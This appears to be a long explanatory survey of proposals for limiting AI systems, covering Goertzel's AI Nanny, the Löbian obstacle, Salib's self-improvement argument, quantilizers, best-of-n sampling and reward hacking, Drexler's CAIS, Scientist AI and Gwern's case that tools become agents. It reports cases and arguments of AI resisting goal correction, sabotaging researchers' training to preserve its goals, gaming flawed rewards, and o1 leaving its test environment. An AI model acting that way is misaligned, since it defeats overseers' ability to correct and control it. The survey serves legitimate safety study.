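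Hardware limits are no use if the system can buy computing power online or change its own code. Trazzi and Yampolskiy therefore propose writing a rule against self-modification into the program, or encrypting the source code. They recognise that the system might talk people into lifting the restriction, but argue that an AI of at most human intelligence would lack the superhuman persuasion to do so. This argument is too quick, because fraudsters with only human intelligence regularly talk employees into handing over passwords.

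The proposal also includes a list of human biases to build into the AI. The planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long things take, is meant to stop the AI from planning a successful takeover. Functional fixedness would make it use objects only in the usual ways, so it would not hack anything. Status quo bias would make it favour inaction. But people with all these biases have organised coups, and an AI that plans too poorly to take over will also be bad at running a warehouse. Trazzi and Yampolskiy call for caution, warning that some of the biases lead to irrational behaviour.

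They also acknowledge the larger weaknesses. The scheme assumes that the first AGI will be a neural-network imitation of the brain. General intelligence may be impossible under such heavy constraints, and the design offers no path to a safe superintelligence. Preventing self-improvement may be very difficult, and may even conflict with corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it. Another gap is that a ceiling on each system does not limit how many systems someone runs, and many systems together can do things that one cannot.

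### A guardian that cannot grow

Even a perfectly obedient weak AI would not stop somebody else from building a strong one. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a limited system whose job would be to stop others from building strong AI. He developed the idea in a 2012 journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*. The Nanny would delay the Singularity, the point at which superhuman AI makes technological change too fast for people to follow, until people understood how to bring it about safely.

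Goertzel's Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to worldwide surveillance, and in control of a large force of robots. Its built-in goals would include strong inhibitions against changing those goals, against rapidly changing its own intelligence, and against doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand. It would have to prevent any technology that threatened its work, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he calls somewhat arbitrary. Until then, the Nanny could not make itself dramatically more intelligent, which he accepts as a temporary sacrifice.

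The Nanny's rivals would not be bound by its limit on self-improvement. Suppose the Nanny begins ten times as capable as an undetected secret project, and the project improves by 20 per cent a year. If the Nanny stands still, its lead disappears in less than 13 years. If it improves by 5 per cent a year, which might be slow enough to satisfy the inhibition, the lead lasts about 17. To stay ahead for all 200 years without improving, the Nanny would have to hold everyone else's progress to about 1.2 per cent a year. These figures are only illustrative, but a rival that improves faster by a steady margin will eventually catch up, however large the initial lead.

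The Nanny therefore has to stop anything else in the world from exceeding its own capability limit. Its designers could let it grow whenever a threat grew, but then its capability would depend on its fastest-growing rival, and nobody could state a limit in advance. The Nanny's job seems to require both a known limit and certainty that it will keep up with threats, but its designers can't give it both.

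Goertzel answered the objection that somebody might build a technology smarter than the Nanny by saying that the Nanny would be much smarter than people, like an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees. The analogy doesn't address the objection, because chimpanzees can't build machines smarter than their supervisor. He gave a similar reply to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who had argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. Goertzel thought this applied mainly to an AI competing with rough equals, and the Nanny would have none unless someone got past its defences. Both replies depend on surveillance that misses almost nothing for two centuries.

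A mistake in the Nanny's goals would also be hard to correct, since the Nanny would resist changes to them. Goertzel calls this a tough problem without a perfect solution. He suggests instructing the Nanny to stay open to the possibility that it has misunderstood its instructions, but concedes that it might misunderstand that instruction too.

According to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a Friendly AI, a superintelligence that reliably shares human values. Goertzel found it implausible that a Nanny could be as hard to build as an AI that keeps its goals through radical self-improvement. He is probably right that a system that hardly changes avoids one very hard problem, but its initial goals still have to be right, and a Nanny would control the world's robots.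 He also expected the task to be easier for an AI with an explicit list of goals than for one whose designers only weakly understood how it worked internally. Today's frontier models are much closer to the second kind.

### Proving a successor safe

An agent might have its own reasons not to improve itself, even if nobody tries to stop it. One reason comes from mathematical logic and applies to an agent that requires proof.

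Imagine an agent that takes an action only after proving, in some formal proof system T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a smarter successor that will follow the same rule and use the same system. Since it can't foresee a smarter agent's actions and check them one by one, it needs a general guarantee. T must prove the following for every action a:

If T proves that a is safe, then a is safe.

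Löb's theorem, from 1955, restricts what a proof system can prove about its own reliability, even though anyone who uses the system presumably trusts it. If T is strong enough to do arithmetic, it can prove "if T proves P, then P" only when it can already prove P. The agent can therefore prove that the successor's proofs are reliable only for actions it can already prove safe. If it could do this for every action, T would prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones, and its proofs would be worthless.

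The agent can get round the theorem by giving the successor a weaker proof system, one that T can prove sound. The successor must then give its own successor a weaker system still, so each generation can prove less than the one before. LessWrong's *Tiling agents* calls the difficulty the Löbian obstacle. (An agent "tiles" when it builds similar or slightly better agents that do the same, like a repeating pattern on a floor.)

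Such an agent would be very cautious about improving itself, but few real decision-makers demand proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. An agent that accepts a 99.9 per cent chance that its successor is safe can go ahead.

Demski and colleagues then sketch proofs that certain agents of this kind have no reason to modify themselves. The agents use updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it knew which situation it would face. In the simplest version, the agent picks a single plan covering every possible situation. If its rewards depend only on its outward behaviour, any plan that includes self-modification has an equivalent without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

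This result covers less than the calculator example because the agent has already found the best of all possible plans, so faster or better thinking would gain it nothing. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because real agents can't choose everything in one enormous calculation. They also give a version in which the agent makes one decision at a time. This version also assumes that the agent's separate decisions don't work against each other, which comes close to assuming that the agent trusts itself.

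### Whether an AI would fear its successor

Two authors have argued that an AI would decline to improve itself for the same reason that people worry about building AI. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) uses an economic model in which the strong take what the weak have. An AI that makes paper clips would want enough power to seize everyone's resources. Gans assumes that it can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires one specialised in gaining power. But that specialist would be stronger than its creator, have different goals and take the creator's resources too. The paper-clip AI would end up with no paper clips, so it leaves the specialist switched off.

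The argument does not rule out self-improvement in general. Gans's AI still switches on research AIs, because he assumes that they can't seize anything. That assumption requires knowledge to be cleanly separate from power, which is hard to believe of research into computer security, for example. Gans also concedes that the original problem returns if one integrated AI can learn new abilities while holding itself to its old goals.

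Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, tries to avoid those assumptions. He considers an AI that retrains itself instead of switching on a separate specialist, and argues that it still can't be sure of keeping its goals. Training rewards an AI for meeting a target, but the AI may learn to value something that merely coincided with the target during training. In one experiment he cites, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests in a setting that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to a setting with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

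Suppose an AI rewarded for making paper clips has come to value bending metal. If it retrains itself to make more clips, the new version may discover casting and come to value that instead. The new version makes more clips, but by the old version's values the change is a disaster. The old version can't copy its goal of bending metal into the new one, because that goal is spread across billions of weights that it can't interpret any better than people can.

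Salib argues that whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: seeing the risk, improving itself, and making an improved version keep its goals. He expects them in that order, because most people can follow the argument that AI is dangerous, only a few can advance the field, and nobody has worked out how to make an improved AI keep its goals. He predicts that progress will level off once AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if the AIs have any influence over it. The pause would give people time to solve the problem of preserving goals before an AI does. An AI that solved it for its own goals could then improve without limit, whether or not those goals suited anyone else.

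One reply is that an AI can become more capable without creating a successor whose goals might differ, for example by adding processors, using better tools or running copies of itself. Salib answers that a goal such as "maximise the metal that I bend" turns every copy into a competitor, that large groups of agents often drift from their members' aims, and that even great speed might change an AI's priorities. He grants that better hardware is relatively low-risk but thinks building it would be conspicuous. These answers don't cover an AI that deletes each copy when its task is finished, or tools such as calculators, which have no goals.

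A second weakness is that an AI may have reason to fear improving itself and still do it. Suppose it expects to achieve 10 units of what it values if it stays as it is, 100 if it improves and keeps its goals, and none if it improves and loses them. It should improve itself if the chance of keeping its goals exceeds 10 per cent. Salib himself expects developers to stop running old models once they have better ones. If the prospect of being shut down cuts what the AI expects to achieve by staying as it is from 10 units to 1, any chance above 1 per cent is enough.

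The most serious difficulty is that the AI may not be the one deciding whether to improve itself. Researchers decide whether to train a new model, even when an existing model helps train it, and people set up the experiments in which coding agents rewrite themselves. Salib acknowledges that people could push AI past human level on their own, perhaps using narrow systems that are unaware of their own goals. METR's finding in 2026 that research-related abilities were growing fast does not refute his prediction, since the models it tested had little control over whether they were improved. For the same reason, the prediction offers little protection while people remain in charge of training.

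Salib suggests that a few capable AIs might prevent people from building a superintelligence by corrupting researchers' data, putting bugs in their code or damaging their hardware. He presents this as a way AIs might succeed where human coordination fails. But AIs that sabotaged training to protect their present goals would have the same reason to sabotage developers' attempts to correct those goals.

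## Quantilizers: limiting how hard a system optimises

A system that never rewrites itself can still do harm by pursuing its goal too hard. Suppose a company's measure of success is accurate for 9,999 of 10,000 possible plans, but gives the highest score to the remaining plan, which would ruin the company. A program that picks the highest-scoring plan will choose the ruinous one every time, while a manager who picks at random has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing it.

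This is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) collects real cases from machine learning. A program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners never finished the race. It circled in one spot and hit the same boost repeatedly because that scored more points. Simulated creatures that researchers evolved to walk fast grew large legs and fell over.

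A quantilizer is a design that limits this kind of search by restricting how far a system's choices can depart from ordinary ones. It does not change the system's knowledge or skills.

### Stopping at "good enough"

A simpler remedy is to build a satisficer, an agent that stops once a result is good enough. If its target is an expected nine paper clips, it accepts a 90 per cent chance of ten and does not try to get more.

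Stuart Armstrong described a flaw in this idea in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, a 2011 post on LessWrong. A maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility, so it does at least as well as the satisficer by the satisficer's own measure. A satisficer can therefore reach its target by becoming a maximiser, and this may be the easiest way if it can edit its own code. This adds to the incentive to self-improve that most goals already create.

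A reader gave the example of Sally, a satisficer whose target is an expected nine clips. She enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight clips. If she wins, she is offered nine, and then ten if she turns down the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5 clips. A maximiser would hold out for ten and so expect nine. Sally can therefore meet her target only by becoming a maximiser before the toss.

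Another reader replied that a satisficer could choose a whole strategy in advance, including the refusal, and would then not need to rewrite itself. That is right, but in this game such a satisficer behaves exactly like a maximiser. Making every clip after the ninth worthless doesn't solve the problem either, because the agent then maximises its chance of having nine, and may count them again and again.

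More basically, a threshold does not determine which of the good-enough actions the agent will take. An agent that needs nine paper clips could buy a box of them or seize a factory, and either would meet the threshold. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* introduces a later family of designs, in which the agent aims to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a set target. This removes the reason to overshoot, though very different actions can hit the same target.

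### Choosing at random from the best

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise version of "good enough", which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. Her quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible action, such as the probability that a person would take it. It ranks the actions by estimated utility and keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a fraction q of the trusted probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their trusted probabilities.

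With q = 0.1, the quantilizer picks from the top tenth. With q = 1, it samples from the whole trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser over the actions in that distribution.

The design comes with a guarantee, which takes two steps to derive. Let P(a) be the trusted probability of action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The quantilizer discards everything below the top fraction q and scales up the rest by 1/q, so that the probabilities again add up to 1. No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as before:

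Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, which may be zero but not negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(a)c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the sum on the right is the expected harm of the trusted distribution. So a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most ten times the expected harm of the trusted distribution. The derivation uses no other fact about c, so the designers don't have to know which actions are harmful or specify c. They only need to know that expected harm is small under the trusted distribution.

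Taylor also showed that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves higher estimated utility. To cover every possible kind of harm, the guarantee must hold even when a single action causes all the harm. The agent therefore can't choose any action more than 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution does. It gets the most estimated utility under that cap by choosing the best actions as often as the cap allows and never choosing the others, which is what a quantilizer does.

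### What each step costs

Suppose that the estimated utilities of actions drawn from the trusted distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and that one in 10,000 of these actions is disastrous. A quantilizer that samples from the top fraction q then gets an average estimated utility of 1 − q/2, and its chance of disaster is at most 1/(10,000q).

| q | Mean estimated utility | Greatest chance of disaster |
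|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 0.5 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 1 in 10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99995 | no guarantee |

Most of the usefulness comes with little added risk. Moving from imitation to q = 0.1 raises mean utility by 0.45 and adds at most 9 disasters per 10,000 decisions. Going on to q = 0.01 raises it by another 0.045 and adds up to 90 more disasters, so the maximum added risk per unit of utility is 100 times as high.

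The best value of q depends on how bad the disaster is. If the disaster would subtract 50 units, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 guarantees a net result of at least 0.90, while q = 1 and q = 0.01 guarantee only 0.495. If it would subtract 5,000 units or more, no value of q gives a better guarantee than plain imitation.

These figures are worst cases, in which every disastrous action ranks near the top. If disastrous actions were scattered evenly through the ranking, the chance of disaster would stay at 1 in 10,000 whatever q was, and choosing at random would add no safety. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) makes this point about agents whose reward signal is faulty in some situations. Randomising helps because the faulty situations tend to be the ones the agent prefers.

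The risk also builds up over repeated decisions. At q = 0.1, 1,000 decisions could cause one disaster on average. If each decision independently carried the full 1-in-1,000 risk, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63 per cent, compared with about 10 per cent under imitation.

That calculation assumes that each decision does its harm separately. Suppose instead that a safe has a ten-digit code and the trusted distribution picks every digit at random. Dialling this way opens the safe once in 10 billion attempts on average. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses one digit at a time and ranks the right digit first each time, it opens the safe on every attempt. Each choice stays within the limit of making a digit at most ten times as likely, but over ten choices those factors multiply to 10 billion.

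A quantilizer could avoid this by ranking whole sequences of actions, which keeps the overall limit at ten but makes the system less useful. With ten decisions of the kind in the table, the mean utility per decision falls from 0.95 to about 0.66, and with 100 decisions it falls to about 0.55, hardly better than imitation. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a 2018 post by Vanessa Kosoy, extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient way to compute their plans. But it assumes that the costs of different decisions are independent, which is not true in the safe example.

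### Where the guarantee runs out

All of this safety comes from the trusted distribution. MIRI gives the example of a system that has to reduce cancer rates and could do so by making another fatal disease more common. A quantilizer would be unlikely to choose that plan if the trusted distribution gave it a very low probability. Somebody has to supply such a distribution, and the obvious source is a record of what people have done. That record can go out of date, since share traders' habits from twenty years ago may have been harmless then but may not be in a market full of trading programs.

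Even a good record may not satisfy the assumptions. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have hidden effects worth 100 units of good and the other half do 100 units of harm, so people do no net harm on average. A quantilizer might choose only from the harmful half and do 100 units of harm each time. The guarantee still holds, but it is useless because it only limits harm to 500 units, which is ten times the ordinary average of 50 when the good is left out. MIRI's summary lists this among the design's weaknesses.

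Carey worked out which strategy gives the best guarantee in three situations. If hidden effects can be very bad but only slightly good, a quantilizer is best. If they can be very good but the possible losses are limited, the designer should either imitate or maximise. If they have no limit in either direction, only imitation offers any guarantee. In *When to use quantilization* (2019), he suggests that the last case is the right model for a fully general, autonomous task, because the system's actions may have complicated effects far into the future.

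He also tested quantilizers in three simulated games, using recordings of people playing. In each game the system received a flawed measure of success. One measure rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an agent that maximised this measure leaned until it fell over. Judged by the real aim, the quantilizers did better than the maximiser in all three games. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation with the hopping robot, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including the only one where the theory gave a guarantee.

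A shortage of data may partly explain this. Carey had 380 recordings of the pinball game, so the top 1 per cent is about four recordings, and a program that learns from so few will copy them badly. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the design as more of a theoretical tool than something people could build.

A quantilizer loses the most usefulness on tasks that ordinary actions almost never accomplish. Suppose one human plan in a million would cure a disease. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of picking such a plan. To have an even chance, it needs q to be two in a million, which allows the risk of disaster to be up to 500,000 times the risk under the trusted distribution. If one ordinary plan in 10,000 is disastrous, that limit is above 100% and guarantees nothing. The guarantee is therefore useful only when disasters are much rarer than successes under the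 trusted distribution, and nobody has reason to expect that for the hardest problems. A quantilizer also can't pick a plan to which the distribution gives zero probability, whatever the value of q.

A quantilizer might also pick an action that creates a maximiser, a problem Armstrong found with satisficers. MIRI replies that building a maximiser is a good way to reach a threshold but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. If one in a million trusted actions would launch a dangerous maximiser, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking such an action in each decision.

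The reply is sound but incomplete. Programmers write and run optimising software every day, so doing this would not be unusual under a distribution based on their work. The quantilizer's limit does not apply to what the new program does once it is running. Choosing at random is also no protection by itself. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses decision rules including a version of quantilizers in which every option starts out equally likely. Such a distribution does not make an option that seizes power any less likely than the others.

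### Best-of-n sampling

Developers of language models use a close relative of the quantilizer called best-of-n sampling. A model writes n answers to the same question, a second model called a reward model scores them, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends this as a simpler method that works almost as well.

Choosing the best of n samples has the same kind of bound. An answer can be chosen only if it is among the n samples, so it becomes at most n times as likely. If utilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best of ten samples averages 0.91, while a quantilizer with the same tenfold limit averages 0.95. But sampling doesn't need an explicit list of actions, because the model itself serves as the trusted distribution.

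If the scorer never makes a mistake, more samples always help. A model that is right 10 per cent of the time has a 99.5 per cent chance of producing at least one right answer in 50 attempts. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this calculation but warns that real reward models make mistakes. Beyond roughly 64 to 256 samples, these mistakes dominate and accuracy levels off or falls.

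*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured the fall for a small model with 3 billion weights. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3 per cent and dropped to 71.5 per cent with 512 samples. On BigBench-Hard, which contains varied reasoning problems, it dropped from 17.3 to 1.7 per cent. The extra computing power made the system worse because a larger sample contains more odd answers that the reward model happens to score highly.

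*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites a result that an early rise followed by a decline is inevitable for a broad class of such methods. But *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds four possible patterns, including steady improvement. The pattern depends on whether right or wrong answers are more common among those with the very highest scores.

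Suppose half of a model's answers are right. Scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for right answers, and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 for wrong ones. Right answers score higher on average, so picking the higher-scoring of two samples raises accuracy from 50 to 59 per cent. But above a score of 4, wrong answers outnumber right ones by about 17 to 1, so with enough samples the highest-scoring answer will almost always be wrong.

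### Penalties for leaving the reference model

Developers also train models directly on a reward model's scores. To stop the trained model from drifting too far, they usually add a penalty based on its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model, normally the version before this training. The KL divergence is the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is than the reference model to give an answer, averaged over the trained model's answers.

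Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton ran the classic experiment on such training in 2022, using one fixed reward model in place of human judges and optimising against other, imperfect reward models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, report that the fixed model's score at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, retraining the reward models on new feedback slowed the problem, but each round helped less than the last.

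The 2022 experiment did not establish how the turning point depends on the amount of feedback. Aouad and colleagues derive an answer. If M is the number of times a judge has compared two answers and K is the permitted KL divergence, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If K is well below log M, developers leave some of the information in the feedback unused, and if it is well above, they risk optimising for the reward model's mistakes. For best-of-n sampling, K is close to log n − 1, so the sensible number of samples grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

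To test the formula, they used a reward model with 70 billion weights as the judge and trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The predicted dependence on M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the best achievable gain, and about 95 to 96 per cent when they added random errors to the judge's choices. For the smallest reward models, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the curve's exact shape is less certain than its flatness. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, raises √log M by only 40 per cent. The judge was an AI, and people may make different kinds of mistakes.

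A KL penalty discourages departures from the reference model whether or not they lead to better answers. Yu and colleagues argue that a related method, which keeps the distribution of selected answers close to the original, is too cautious for the same reason. They instead lower the score of each answer that looks unlike the model's typical output. With this correction, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 82.6 per cent and was still 81.1 per cent at 512 samples, but on BigBench-Hard it fell from 18.5 to 11.0 per cent. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer gave 22.1 per cent on BigBench-Hard, which suggests that using the reward model's scores reduced accuracy on those problems.

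A KL limit protects less well against rare disasters than a quantilizer does, because it restricts only the average departure from the reference model, while a quantilizer limits how much more likely any action can become. If the reference model would choose a disastrous action 1 time in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would choose it at most 1 time in 1,000. This quantilizer has a KL divergence of about 2.3 from the reference model, but another system with the same divergence could choose the disaster 32 per cent of the time.

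## Narrow tools and services in place of general agents

A quantilizer is little use for tasks such as curing a disease. For these, a developer could instead let a system search as hard as it can, but confine it to one field and let people decide what to do with the results. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, already works this way. It is extremely good at one difficult problem but can't write an email or order lab supplies. Supporters of narrow AI hope that enough systems like this could together provide most of what people want from a general one.

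### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* sorts AI systems by autonomy, generality and intelligence (level of ability), whose initials spell AGI. Aguirre sees the main danger in systems that are high in all three.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic lawnmower | High | Low | Low |
| AlphaFold | Low | Low | High |
| Future car that outdrives any person | High | Low | High |
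| Artificial general intelligence | High | High | High |

A self-driving car could still crash, but it could hardly outwit people who wanted to take it off the road. To escape human control, a system would probably need skills in several fields, such as hacking, making money and persuading people, and the freedom to use them. Lowering a system's autonomy, generality or intelligence should therefore help, and Aguirre would support this with caps on training compute. This approach is less useful against deliberate misuse, because a narrow program that designs viruses would be dangerous in the hands of anyone who wanted to start an epidemic.

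Researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Their joint report, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, adopts Aguirre's framework and describes a way to limit each property.

Developers can limit an agent's autonomy by running it in a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts its direct effects on the outside world. Those effects can be harmful, as in July 2025, when an AI agent at a software company deleted material that its user wanted to keep. But a sandboxed agent also can't repair the real files directly, so someone has to check its work and copy it out of the sandbox.

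Generality is harder to reduce because a general model learns many subjects at once. Developers can use "machine unlearning", further training that suppresses a model's ability in a chosen field such as biological weapons. Unlearning also removes some legitimate uses, and developers have struggled to make the suppression last.

Limiting intelligence means matching the model to the job, so that a simple request goes to a weaker model. This saves money and reduces risk. However, people can sometimes split a harmful task into pieces that each look harmless, and a weaker model may be able to do every piece. The contributors acknowledge that none of these methods is always reliable, and that systems built with them can't always compete with unrestricted ones.

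### General ability without a general agent

One worry about narrow tools is that each new task needs a new tool. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) addresses this with Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), a design in which one service builds new ones. If a customer wants to translate contracts from Welsh, that service designs, trains, tests and releases a translator. Together, the services could eventually handle any task, although no single one could.

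K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that a general agent would add nothing customers need. He says they value what AI does for them, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and that services could do all of it.

CAIS separates learning from use. Drexler compares a released system to an expert who can no longer form long-term memories but still solves problems brilliantly. The translator may know a lot about history and chemistry, because that helps it translate, but translating one text does not change how it translates the next. When users report mistakes, the reports go to the development service, which trains and tests a new version. Self-driving cars could likewise run fixed software while a central development service learned from the fleet's millions of miles of driving a day.

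AI could still help to improve AI. One service might look for better training methods while others designed chips or wrote tests, and each could use what the others produced. The organisation would then be improving itself recursively, even though no single program was. Drexler expects this to lead to superhuman services, with no obvious limit on the pace. CAIS therefore restricts what each product can do and how it can change, but not how capable the whole collection becomes. Some of its development services would also be narrow but very good at programming, which is the combination that worried Turchin.

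In Drexler's view, people could supervise this process without slowing it down if they stayed out of individual steps. He distinguishes participation, in which a person does part of the work while everything else waits, from guidance and monitoring, which can go on alongside the work. Guidance means setting objectives and judging results. Monitoring means watching what the process uses and produces, and intervening if something looks wrong.

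This arrangement is safe only to the extent that the supervisors understand what they see. By 2026 the leading developers were using AI for much of their internal oversight, including safety tests. The Singapore report warns that human operators may struggle to understand and verify that oversight.

A service that only gives advice might manipulate the people who follow it, as an Oracle AI could. Drexler traces this problem to the way developers score advice. Suppose a client has a 50 per cent chance of accepting a plan worth 100 units to them and a 95 per cent chance of accepting one worth 60. A service scored on results would recommend the worse plan, because it yields 57 units on average and the better one yields 50. It could raise its score further by exaggerating. A service scored on what a plan would be worth if the client followed it would recommend the better plan, and would gain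 nothing by making the client more likely to accept. But Drexler recognises that an adviser that tells people what they like to hear may attract more customers.

He also acknowledges the design's limits. There is no sharp boundary between safe services and a dangerous agent, and some combinations of services could behave in ways that nobody planned. CAIS would also make general agents easier to build, so he thinks somebody probably will build one unless others prevent it. He hopes that superhuman security services would already exist by then. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, a forum comment, makes a similar point about trustworthy AI in general. People who learn to build it, whether from tools or not, could probably use the same methods to build an untrustworthy agent.

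### A predictor without goals

CAIS includes some agents, but only ones with bounded tasks. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that is not an agent. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Mila institute in Montreal, and his co-authors call it Scientist AI because it is meant to understand the world without acting on it.

One part of Scientist AI, the world model, would propose theories to explain the available data. Another part would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. A doctor who asked whether a drug damages the liver might get a probability of 2 per cent, with reasons the doctor could question further. Chatbots learn partly by imitating people and partly by pleasing them, and can pick up deception from both. Scientist AI would instead learn to explain why people lie, which it could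 do without lying itself.

Its developers would have to make sure it did not acquire goals by accident. Bengio and colleagues propose fixing its training target independently of anything it causes in the world, so that it could not improve its score by changing events. But a prediction can still influence events, as an election forecast may when it persuades some people not to vote. The system would therefore predict what would happen in an imagined world where it did not exist or had no effect. This would make its predictions somewhat less accurate, since voters in the real world may have read the forecast.

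They also argue that Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power, whereas experiments suggest that current systems can become more deceptive with it. They reason that Scientist AI's training problem has a single best solution, and that more computing power should bring the system closer to it. This is a sensible aim, but it gives less assurance about a system that has not yet reached that solution.

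Scientist AI could help researchers directly and also act as a guardrail for agents that other people build. Before an agent acted, the predictor would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if that probability was too high. Small risks would add up over many actions, as they do for a quantilizer, so the predictor would have to check whole plans as well as single steps.

### Why tools tend to become agents

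The distinction between tool AI and agent AI goes back to a 2011 discussion by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. An agent would make the same calculation and then drive the route. Karnofsky concluded that an AI could be both powerful and safe if its programmers instructed it to display the best action instead of carrying it out.

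Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that people would not keep using tools in place of agents, because agents would be worth more to their users and would become more intelligent than tools.

The economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only some of its steps get faster. If a person accounts for a fraction h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. If people cause half the delay in a share-trading system, for example, speeding up the rest can at most double its speed. As the AI gets faster, the person accounts for a larger share of the total time, so removing the person speeds up the process more. Removing the person doubles the speed when the AI and the person each take one second, but makes the process 11 times as fast once the AI needs only a tenth of a second.

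People may also stop improving the decisions. In "advanced chess", where players may consult a computer, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose between moves the machine suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. A person who approves every decision but can no longer judge them provides little safety. People also tend to check less carefully as they come to trust a tool.

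Gwern's less familiar and more damaging argument is that a system that can choose its own data needs much less of it to learn. Suppose a drug becomes poisonous at some unknown dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams. Researchers testing random doses would need about 2,000 tests to locate that threshold to within a milligram on average. A system that chooses each dose after seeing the last result can start in the middle and halve the range each time, which takes ten tests.

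Letting a system choose what to compute and what to learn from can also make it more capable. A neural network does better if it can concentrate on the important parts of an image, or spend longer on a difficult question. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict moves from records of human games, and became superhuman only after playing against itself and trying positions that were not in the records. A fixed set of expert examples doesn't show how to recover from the worst mistakes, because experts avoid making them. A tool that learns only from such examples may be safe in the sense of having no goals, but still fail badly in an unusual situation.

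Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so it can match the tool when acting doesn't help and beat it when acting does. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, and it compares only performance. An agent that could behave like a tool won't necessarily do so when its users want it to. Gwern also accepts that agents are harder to build and can need far more computing power to train.

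A tool may become an agent even if nobody sets out to build one. *Tools want to become agents* imagines a tool asked to find the best plan for reaching a goal with its owner's resources. The tool is one of those resources, perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it act. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more agent-like. Its example is OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix broken tests. It also says laboratories are deliberately making AI more agentic because users want it.

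The market has largely moved toward agents, as Gwern expected. The Singapore report describes a sharp increase in the use of AI agents in 2025, along with greater autonomy. But it also lists doubts about their reliability and security among the main barriers to adoption, so autonomy also reduces usefulness in some ways.

### Agents with a narrow job

Drexler's design is a good answer to part of the argument about learning, although his report does not address Gwern by name. Most of the choices in Gwern's examples, such as which pictures to train on or how to arrange a network, are made during development. In CAIS, a development service could make these choices and then release a product that doesn't make any of them.

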